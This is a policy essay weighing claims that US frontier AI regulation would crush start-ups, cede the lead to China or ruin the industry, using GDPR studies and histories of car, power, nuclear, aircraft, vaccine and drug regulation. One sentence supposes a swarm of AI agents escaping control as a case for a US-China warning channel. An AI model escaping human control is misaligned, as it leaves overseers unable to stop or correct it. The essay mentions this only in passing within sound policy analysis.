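Start-up investors make the broadest case that regulation would drive out small companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm helps fund Leading the Future, wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy was now the greatest threat to small technology companies. Their firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models largely alone. They are right that open weights help small firms, which can use them to build products without paying a large laboratory for every query. But rules on use can apply to many more small firms than rules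 on frontier development do, as Colorado's original law showed.

### What Europe's privacy law did to small firms

The best evidence that technology regulation can hurt small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018. It requires organizations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see and delete their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

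*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that GDPR, the EU's privacy law, caused about a third of the available apps to leave the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of demand and entry, the paper estimated that app use and the benefit to consumers would both fall by about a third in the long run. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successful apps. The estimate does not count the value of better privacy. It also relies on the timing of the changes, so anything else that affected the store in mid-2018 could account for part of them.

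Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. In the first version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), they estimated that, relative to US deals, the weekly number of EU deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit both places equally, but not for a boom only in the United States. It also covers only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would act.

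**Concentration.** In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. The drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had both faded overall by the end of 2018, but the rise in concentration lasted longer among advertising vendors.

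These three findings are consistent and hard to dismiss, but they are a poor forecast of what FRONTIER would do. The GDPR applies to almost every organization that handles Europeans' personal data, so even one person with a free app had to comply or leave. The frontier bills would cover a handful of companies, and even the smallest would probably have spent well over $100 million on a single model. The drop of a third in the number of apps is almost no evidence about whether such a company would close.

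The study of website vendors is more relevant because it shows how small firms can lose customers to large ones under a new law. The websites presumably thought a large vendor was safer. Something similar could happen in AI even if the law exempts start-ups. A hospital choosing between two models may prefer the one that an outside auditor has checked, and an exempt start-up would have no audit to show. The start-up could pay for an audit voluntarily, but the exemption was meant to spare it that expense.

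The investment study also applies to start-ups, because their investors are betting that the company will become large and care about the rules it will face then. Under FRONTIER, the cost of following those rules would be modest compared with the company's spending. A licensing law that set no deadline for the regulator to decide could deter investors long before the company became large.

### Do large developers want to keep rivals out?

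Regulatory capture means that an industry or its biggest firms obtain regulation that serves their interests. In one version, which economists call raising rivals' costs, a company supports an expensive rule because the rule hurts its competitors more.

The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* applied this suspicion to OpenAI's June blueprint, saying that the company's request for mandatory testing probably reflected both real safety concerns and business interests. It argued that reviews before release would favor large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. American companies have been adopting those models partly because of their price, so OpenAI stands to gain from their exclusion.

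The thresholds exempt most of the largest developers' rivals. Under the July FRONTIER bill, OpenAI and Anthropic would face far more duties than a start-up, and only companies of their size would have to hire a verifier. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to choose a rule that imposed the highest costs on itself. The wider industry has not rushed to support the bill either. Broadband Breakfast noted that the trade group CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising it.

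This reply works well for FRONTIER but is weaker for other proposals. The start-ups that most threaten OpenAI are the few with enough money to build frontier models, and a computing threshold would cover them. Publishers of free weights also threaten OpenAI, and a strict liability rule could make them stop publishing. A license without a size test, or with slow reviews, would protect the established laboratories from both kinds of competitor.

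Regulatory capture can also happen after a law passes. The regulator would rely on technical experts, many of whom have worked for the same few laboratories or hope to. The July bill guards against this among verifiers by having Congress's auditors review their independence every year. It has no similar safeguard for the Under Secretary's staff, and a rule against moving straight from the agency to a developer would be a simple addition.

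## Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Opponents of regulation often argue that Congress should leave American AI laboratories alone because it cannot regulate Chinese ones. They say that American rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers continued at full speed, that the gap between them would close, and that the United States would lose more from this than it gained in safety.

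President Trump made the argument in general terms, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on September 14, according to The Independent's *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*. Others were more specific. Speaker Johnson's warning about losing the race to China concerned an emergency session in which Congress "just races in". Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, she was promoting that federal legislation at the time, so she was objecting to state laws, not federal rules.

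David Sacks made the broadest claim in late June, after the Chinese start-up Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a strong model. "We cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down," he said, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). The Trump administration's own restrictions on two Anthropic models were still in force that week.

Dario Amodei, who wants a slower pace, accepts much of this reasoning. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because if they slowed any further, unrestrained Chinese projects would pull ahead.

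### How far ahead are American models?

Since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average up to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 disagree about how far China trails the US and whether the gap is growing. CAISI, which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points to an independent index that showed it holding steady. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July that the gap, which had been six to ten months for most of 2025, had shrunk, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models were four months behind on average in the first months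 of 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which campaigns for open models, reached a similar figure in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, measured only cybersecurity skills.

| Models tested | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About 8 |
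| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch AI | About 4 |
| Best open-weight models, September 2026 | Mozilla | About 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Developers can train toward published questions, perhaps without meaning to, so the higher estimates probably deserve more weight. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might grow to nine months because of export controls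 and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

### How much of the lead would the bills use up?

The July FRONTIER bill would rarely make a company wait, so it would reduce the lead by almost nothing. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft could reduce it more. Suppose the lead is seven months, every American model waits 60 days for approval, and Chinese developers keep up their present pace. If American companies can train their next models during the review, their lead in released models falls to about five months and stays there. If each review also delays the next model, a company that builds three models a year loses about six months a year, and the lead is gone in 14 months. A SAFE AI growth limit that halved the speed of American progress would eliminate the lead just as fast.

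These delays would shorten the period in which only American companies have a given ability, though they wouldn't make a Chinese model arrive sooner. That period is valuable because a company whose model can find flaws in software can help others fix them before Chinese hackers have a similar model. A licensing law could preserve some of this benefit by letting trusted defenders use a model while the government reviews it.

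Delaying a model's release might also slow some Chinese developers, because they can't copy a model that nobody outside the company can use. Two House committee chairs reported in November that some of these developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models and copy their abilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

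Regulation could protect America's lead. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, most of that lead would disappear at once. The July FRONTIER bill would make large developers publish and follow a plan for protecting their weights. Good plans could help the United States more than releasing each model a month earlier.

Whether the remaining loss outweighs the safety gained depends on how large a lead the country needs. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from their policies that their implicit answer is "the larger, the better". On that view there would never be a right time to regulate. It would be more useful to weigh what a particular rule prevents against how many weeks it would take off the lead.

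### What holds Chinese developers back?

Qian identifies advanced chips and memory as the main constraint on Chinese developers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn the extra power into computing without the chips. China is also not drawing large numbers of its researchers back. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Slowing American development would not by itself give Chinese laboratories the chips they lack.

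Export controls are meant to keep those chips scarce, but enforcement has been weak. In November Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained advanced models on restricted Nvidia chips. She accused the Commerce Department of leaving loopholes for overseas data centers, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*. That month the department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*).

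For people who fear a Chinese lead, closing the loopholes is therefore a more direct remedy than leaving American developers unregulated. Supporters of the three leading bills also have reason to worry about the loopholes, because the Commerce Department would enforce those bills too.

### China's own rules

Trump's statement that China has no guardrails is wrong. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file with the government. In practice, that covers public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides whether a service may launch. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

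The review mostly concerns political and other forbidden content and has little to do with the catastrophic risks that the American bills address. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and models must decline at least 95% of the questions they are supposed to refuse.

Still, the procedure resembles MONITOR's more than FRONTIER's, because a company needs the government's permission before offering the service. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have all stayed within months of the frontier under this system. Their progress suggests that requiring approval before release does not have to cripple an industry. But nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the requirement, and a review for catastrophic risk could take longer than one for political content.

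The second step of the China argument holds in a narrower form. China's 2023 measures don't apply to research, or to models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they do little to slow development inside a laboratory. They contain no equivalent to an American limit on the pace of research.

### What Xi said in September

On September 24, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." But in public remarks that day, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026)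 that during the talks he also proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI and continuing to discuss its risks.

Xi does not ask for a slower pace or offer to accept a binding limit in either account, so he gave little support to Amodei's plan either. He also said the two countries should not guard against each other in AI, which may have been a complaint about export controls. But he did not say that AI should be left alone, so Trump cannot fairly cite him for that view.

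### Why American companies use Chinese models

China could also gain ground by winning customers, even if its models stay months behind. In their November report, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' queries to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share may be higher, because these figures exclude companies that run a model on their own computers.

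The committees examined three companies in detail. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on one from Moonshot AI, and DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. All three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. The chairs recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and starting a national program to build American open-weight models. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

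These companies turned to Chinese models while the United States had no federal law on frontier AI, so such a law cannot have caused the switch. A law would also hardly change the price difference. If compliance raised American prices by 1%, an American model that cost 30 times as much as a Chinese one would cost 30.3 times as much. Counting requests also exaggerates China's commercial success. Tom's Hardware reports that closed models took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, though that was before this year's surge in Chinese use.

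Uren finds the report vague about security risks. It warns that ordinary tests may miss hidden problems, but he points out that this is presumably true of any AI system. He thinks the larger danger is that Chinese models are good enough and much cheaper.

Five Democratic senators argued in early August that customers may adopt Chinese models as a precaution if they expect a "black-box" government process to interrupt their access to American ones. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration to complain about the June curbs, which barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI had also limited access to its newest model after talks with officials (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

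The senators wanted a statute with public criteria. They argued in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that "clear standards will strengthen, not weaken, national security" because customers would keep using American models they trusted and the government could still act fast against a real danger.

Some experts told Geo News that the curbs had increased demand for GLM-5.2. That effect is hard to separate from the model's own appeal, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the day after the curbs began, at less than a tenth of Fable 5's price. But the senators are right that a business can plan around a known rule more easily than around a sudden phone call from the White House. Their reasoning supports a predictable law more than a strict one. A license with no deadline for the regulator would leave customers just as unsure about when they could use a new model.

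### Could a developer escape by moving abroad?

A company would gain little by moving abroad if the law covered every frontier model offered to Americans. The laws of California, New York and Illinois already work this way within their own borders. A developer that moved its headquarters to London would still have to obey such a federal law or give up its American customers. Congress should avoid covering only companies based in the United States, because that would give them a reason to leave.

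The government would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory that has no American office and posts its weights online, while an American open-weight developer would have to pay one. Blocking the downloads might not work either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an outright ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Chan considers purchasing rules for companies that do business with the government more workable, and the House chairs recommended something similar. The Chinese government is considering limits on foreign access to the country's leading models, which may reduce the problem.

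Google's data center in Finland, which Trump told TIME he was "not happy" about, is poor evidence that regulation drives AI companies abroad. Google opened a data center in Hamina, Finland, in 2011, long before anyone proposed a frontier AI law. Even if Trump meant a newer project, a company can put computers in Finland and remain subject to American law. Finland is also an unlikely place to move to escape regulation, since it belongs to the European Union, whose AI Act already binds the largest developers.

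The example does show that computing capacity can go abroad when land, power or permits are easier to get there. Trump's threat to penalize companies that build data centers abroad might stop this, but making permits easier to get at home might also stop it.

### Would China join an agreement?

If both countries accepted the same limit, neither would have to give up its position. Amodei told the UN Security Council on September 23 that "no nation can manage this alone" (Mint's *Trump's no 'guardrails' to Xi 'human control'*). Earlier that month, Sacks had said China would be "very unlikely" to join a global agreement on AI regulation.

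Sacks has reason to doubt that the two countries could agree on a limit. China is behind in AI, and a limit that froze both countries at their current level would keep it behind. In July Xi launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which promotes Chinese open-weight models as a challenge to the United States. Each government would also suspect the other of cheating.

The United States and China have reached some agreements on AI. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).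 The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi and said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details of the guardrails, and neither country has announced a limit on what its companies may build.

Narrow agreements between the United States and China look much more likely than a shared limit on the pace of AI development. Both governments would benefit from a prompt warning that a swarm of AI agents had escaped, and neither would have to reveal how good its models are to give one. A limit on training would require inspections of data centers, which are large enough to find but full of commercial and military secrets.

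A shared limit would also require American legislation. The president could promise Xi that American laboratories would stay below a certain amount of computing, but no federal frontier AI statute would let him enforce that limit against a company that refused. The SAFE AI draft would give CAISI that power, and officials could wait to use it until China had accepted a similar limit.

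## What happened when other industries said rules would ruin them?

Car makers, power companies and chemical firms all warned that new rules would be disastrous, then complied at a cost they could afford. But American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors, most small-aircraft production ended, and vaccine makers left the market after rules or lawsuits became too burdensome. Trump's prediction about AI could prove false, as the first three industries' warnings did, or it could come true.

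### How accurate are predictions of cost?

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the best-known study of the question, compared what regulators expected 28 rules to cost with what later researchers measured. Regulators had overestimated the total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution or risk removed about as often as they overestimated it. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on filters, but half of them ignore the rule. Total spending is $10 million instead of $20 million, yet the filters cost what the regulator predicted and the public gets half the benefit. This happened with OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens, according to an earlier version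 of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*.

The earlier version also gives reasons for true overestimates. Companies invent cheaper methods that nobody could have forecast. Agencies often soften a rule at the last minute without revising the cost estimate, and some deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost. Companies are quick to complain when an estimate is too low but have little reason to correct one that is too high.

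Later reviews are less clear. The Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) looked at 47 federal rules and found 16 cost estimates too high, 12 too low and 12 accurate. Regulators had overestimated benefits for 19 rules and underestimated them for two. The EPA (2014) published four case studies of its own rules, but a shortage of cost data limited them. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), two EPA economists and a colleague reviewed research on 13 of the agency's rules and could not say whether the EPA's cost estimates generally ran high or low. They did find that companies had complied with 10 of the rules differently than the EPA expected. Car plants, for example, switched to cleaner paints, though the agency had expected most of them to install expensive equipment to treat the fumes.

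Regulators can also be far too hopeful. The EPA expected refiners to get large amounts of fuel from grasses and farm waste, but the technology did not reach commercial scale. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports that in 2013 the price of the credits refiners used to comply exceeded the agency's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%. An AI standard that assumed there would be a reliable test of a model's intentions would carry a similar risk.

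These studies mostly check the forecasts of government agencies, which have less reason to exaggerate than the companies they regulate. Harrington and colleagues mention a 1980 comparison that included both agency and industry forecasts. The EPA's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

The studies also measure mainly equipment and running costs. Official estimates seldom include disrupted production or slower innovation, so there is usually no prediction of these effects to compare with the outcome. For AI, the equivalents of equipment costs are staff, tests and audits. Delay and liability are more serious for a large developer, but the studies cover them much less, so the history of particular industries is a better guide to them.

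### Car makers and the 1970 Clean Air Act

In September 1970 the Senate was debating a bill to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% within five years. E. N. Cole of General Motors (GM) wrote to the bill's main sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, that this "simply is not technologically possible within the time frame required". In the letter, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970), Cole argued that laboratory cars could achieve very low emissions, but GM did not know how to build millions of cars that would stay as clean for 50,000 miles.

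Ford said the bill that became the Clean Air Act of 1970 "could prevent continued production of automobiles after 1 January 1975", Autocar reports. The industry's trade association told senators that manufacturers would have to shut down, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of such warnings compiled by supporters of regulation.

Congress passed the law but let the EPA suspend the standards for a year if car makers could not meet them. The agency first refused to do so. After a federal appeals court sent the case back, the EPA reconsidered the requests of five manufacturers and granted the extra year in April 1973 (EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973)). It also set weaker interim standards for 1975. Time reported that GM's chairman said he was "dismayed" that these were still too strict, while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the decision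 "capitulation to the domestic auto industry, pure and simple".

Most 1975 models met the interim standards with a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the cost of that year's new emission controls at about $120 a car, when an average car cost nearly $5,000. Because the converter cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, engineers could tune the engine to burn less fuel, and the 1975 models were more efficient than those of 1974. Sales collapsed in 1974 and 1975, mostly because of an oil crisis and a recession. They later recovered, and GM made a record profit in 1978.

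Cole was partly right about the deadline. After more delays, the original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, and Congress relaxed the planned limit on nitrogen oxides. Meeting the limits added several hundred dollars more to the price of a car. But Cole was wrong that nobody could meet them sooner, because by early 1973 Honda and the maker of Mazda had built cars that passed the 1975 test.

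Several things allowed carmakers to adapt. The law set a limit and let companies choose how to meet it. Imported cars had to meet it too, so a manufacturer could raise its prices without losing customers to an exempt rival. The EPA also required gas stations to sell unleaded fuel, because lead ruins catalytic converters. The delays gave engineers more time. Harrington and colleagues point out that protests can postpone a rule until compliance is cheap, which makes the original warning look less reasonable than it was.

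The EPA had to judge the companies' pleas with little information. A 1969 antitrust settlement barred car makers from sharing their emissions research, so the agency held hearings and assessed the technology itself, according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*. An AI regulator could have just as little information.

But federal rules burdened some carmakers more than others. Chrysler, the smallest of Detroit's big three, nearly went bankrupt in 1979 and survived on federal loan guarantees. Its managers partly blamed the rules, whose engineering costs they had to spread over fewer cars than GM did. High fuel prices and a line of large cars few people wanted probably did more damage, but the complaint about engineering costs was fair.

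### Power stations and acid rain

Coal-fired power stations emit sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Before Congress acted in 1990, some industry estimates put the cost of removing it as high as $1,500 a ton. The law capped total emissions and gave power companies permits, each allowing one ton. Plants that could cut their emissions cheaply could sell their spare permits to plants that could not. By early 1999 a permit cost about $150, a tenth of the industry's highest estimate.

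Fraas and colleagues report that power companies spent about $700 million to $900 million a year on the program in 1995 and 1996. That fell within the EPA's forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion, but the most alarming private forecast was badly wrong.

Some of the savings came from better engineering. Scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the smoke, caught about 95% of it instead of the expected 80% to 85%, and broke down less often. Plant operators also found that old boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulfur coal, when engineers had expected only 5%. Part of the savings was luck, because railroad deregulation made it cheaper to bring low-sulfur coal from the West. Emissions would have fallen by about two million tons even without the law. The permit market worked less well than its admirers say, since almost a quarter of the coal-fired units in Morgenstern's review were not using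 their cheapest option in 2002.

In the 1970s, an executive at Firestone's plastics division said that a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make PVC plastic, put the industry "on a collision course with economic disaster". Compliance cost about $20 million a year and raised the price of PVC by around 6%, according to The American Prospect. Within a year of the rule, a new process let factories make PVC with much less exposure.

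When governments phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, car makers needed a new coolant for air conditioners. Drivers did not care which gas it was as long as it cooled the air. In 1986 no factory could make the eventual replacement commercially, but after 1991 most new American cars with air conditioning used it.

### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered about 250 nuclear reactors and canceled roughly half of them, including every one they ordered from 1974 to 1978. They then ordered no more for three decades. At least one company, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, did go bankrupt. It was the main owner of the Seabrook plant, and it filed in January 1988, when the finished reactor still lacked permission to run.

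The way the government regulated nuclear power harmed the industry. A utility needed one license to build a plant and another to operate it, so it could spend billions of dollars before it knew whether it could sell any electricity. Regulators also changed the requirements while plants were under construction, especially after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Workers had to tear out and replace pipes, cables and supports that had been legal when they installed them.

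The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was an extreme case. In the 1960s its owner expected it to cost about $75 million, but it had cost more than $5 billion by the time it was complete. It never sold any power commercially, because the county refused to take part in evacuation planning and the state negotiated its closure. Regulation contributed to the overrun, but so did the owner's decision to enlarge the design and poor management of the work.

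The cost of building nuclear reactors was already climbing before the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that costs, excluding interest, nearly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Some of the increase came from safety rules, and some from builders attempting much larger plants than they had experience with. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labor. Regulation may have caused some of that increase too, because changing requirements are one reason a project needs more supervision.

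The weak economy hurt nuclear power just as much. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to less than half that rate, and many of the plants were no longer needed. Utilities canceled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. Rising interest rates also made each delay more expensive. At 12% interest, a utility that had borrowed $1 billion for an unfinished plant would owe $1.76 billion after five years, even if it did no more work.

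It is hard to say what would have happened with stable rules. Demand was so weak that utilities would surely have canceled many orders anyway, but they might have finished the remaining plants for much less. France also regulated reactor safety, but its costs rose much more slowly because it built a few standard designs repeatedly.

### Small aircraft

The collapse of the American small-aircraft industry had more to do with courts than with regulators. Manufacturers' shipments fell about 95%, from 17,811 planes in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

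A small plane can fly for 40 years, and under the product liability law of most states its maker could face a lawsuit after a crash at any time, even if other people had maintained and perhaps altered the plane for decades. Manufacturers paid about $24 million in claims in 1977 and about $210 million in 1985. They could recover this money only by raising the price of new planes, and they were shipping fewer and fewer of them. Claims per plane shipped rose from about $1,400 in 1977 to more than $100,000 in 1985.

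But the claims did not start the decline. Shipments had already fallen to 4,266 in 1982, when loans were expensive, fuel prices were high and there was a huge stock of used planes for sale. Falling sales and rising claims then made each other worse.

In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna opened a new factory and resumed making piston planes, and American shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000. The recovery suggests that liability had kept manufacturers out of the market. But shipments were still far below their 1978 level, which suggests that most of the old demand had disappeared for other reasons.

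*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that planes became less likely to crash, not more likely as supporters of liability might expect, once they passed the age limit for their makers' liability. The apparent reason is that owners and pilots took more care. An AI developer has more control over a model it runs itself than Cessna had over a 30-year-old plane, so holding the developer liable would probably improve safety more. A developer that publishes a model's weights has less control over how the model is used, so its position is closer to Cessna's.

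### Vaccines

The whooping cough vaccine of the 1980s often caused fever, and many parents believed it caused permanent brain damage in rare cases. Later research did not support that belief, but juries had to decide lawsuits before that research was done. In 1984 the president of Lederle Laboratories told Congress that plaintiffs were demanding 200 times the company's annual sales of the vaccine. Two of the three American suppliers stopped selling it that year, at least for a time, and the government advised doctors to postpone some booster shots because the vaccine was in short supply.

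By 1986 Lederle was charging $11.40 a dose for the vaccine and setting aside $8 of that for liability. A few years before, a dose had cost well under a dollar. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning 1994) attributed most of the increase to the lawsuits. Companies had been leaving the vaccine business since the 1960s because vaccines earned little compared with other drugs. The low profits also made it easier to give up a product that might lead to an enormous claim. The companies could not have solved the problem quickly by improving safety, because they had no better vaccine ready and could not prove that the old one was harmless.

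In 1986 Congress created a program to compensate children injured by vaccines. Families who say a vaccine injured their child must first apply to a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The remaining companies stayed in the market, and in the 1990s a whooping cough vaccine that caused fewer reactions replaced the old one. The program kept compensation but made its cost predictable, which matters to insurers and lenders at least as much as the average amount.

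### Drugs and approval before sale

The 1962 amendments to American drug law are the closest precedent for an AI licensing rule. Before then, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to its safety within a set period, normally 60 days. The amendments required the FDA's explicit approval and proof that the drug worked. They followed the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative widely sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects. An FDA reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law.

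The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects of the 1962 amendments to US drug law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies had introduced about 42 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used earlier market trends to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed essentially all of the drop to it. He also found little evidence that the drugs introduced after the law were better than earlier ones, and estimated that the law hurt consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions would have.

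His critics pointed out that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962, and that a simple count gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough. Scientists may also have used up the easier discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. This suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but explains only part of the decline.

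American drug companies remained very profitable after 1962, and neither side said the industry had been ruined. Rivals had to go through the same review, patents protected the drugs that passed, and patients still needed those drugs. Patients whose treatment came late or never came probably lost the most.

AI developers would have less protection from review delays than drug makers do. A 1984 law restores some of the patent time that drug makers lose to reviews, but Congress could not restore an AI developer's lead in the market. A drug that sells for ten years loses a tenth of that time if its approval takes an extra year. A model that leads the market for six months would lose a third of its lead to a 60-day review, unless its competitors had to wait as long.

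### Which AI bills resemble the dangerous cases?

| Industry | Main pressure from the law | Way to comply | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Emission limits, with extra time | Catalytic converters | Fell, then recovered | Survived |
| Coal power | Tradable sulfur limits | Cleaner coal, scrubbers or permits | Steady | Survived |
| Nuclear construction | Late second license and changing requirements | Rebuilding unfinished plants | Much weaker than expected | New orders ended |
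| Small aircraft | Liability for planes of any age | None for planes already sold | Already falling | Output fell by 95% |
| Whooping cough vaccine | Liability without a predictable limit | No better vaccine ready | Steady, with little profit | Suppliers left |
| Drugs | Approval before sale | Clinical trials | Growing | Fewer new drugs, profitable companies |

The July FRONTIER bill most resembles the cases in which industry survived. Companies already do much of what it requires, they would choose their own methods, and they would have at least a year to prepare. Its halting orders could interrupt a project under way, as the nuclear regulators did, but only for a catastrophic risk, and each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Unlike Europe's privacy law, the bill spares most small firms.

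Under the MONITOR Act, a company would pay to train a model before knowing whether it could sell it, which repeats the worst feature of nuclear licensing. The company would risk less than a reactor builder did, since training takes months and a reactor took a decade, and it could usually correct the model and apply again. One compromise is to follow the pre-1962 drug law and allow the sale unless the regulator objects by a fixed deadline.

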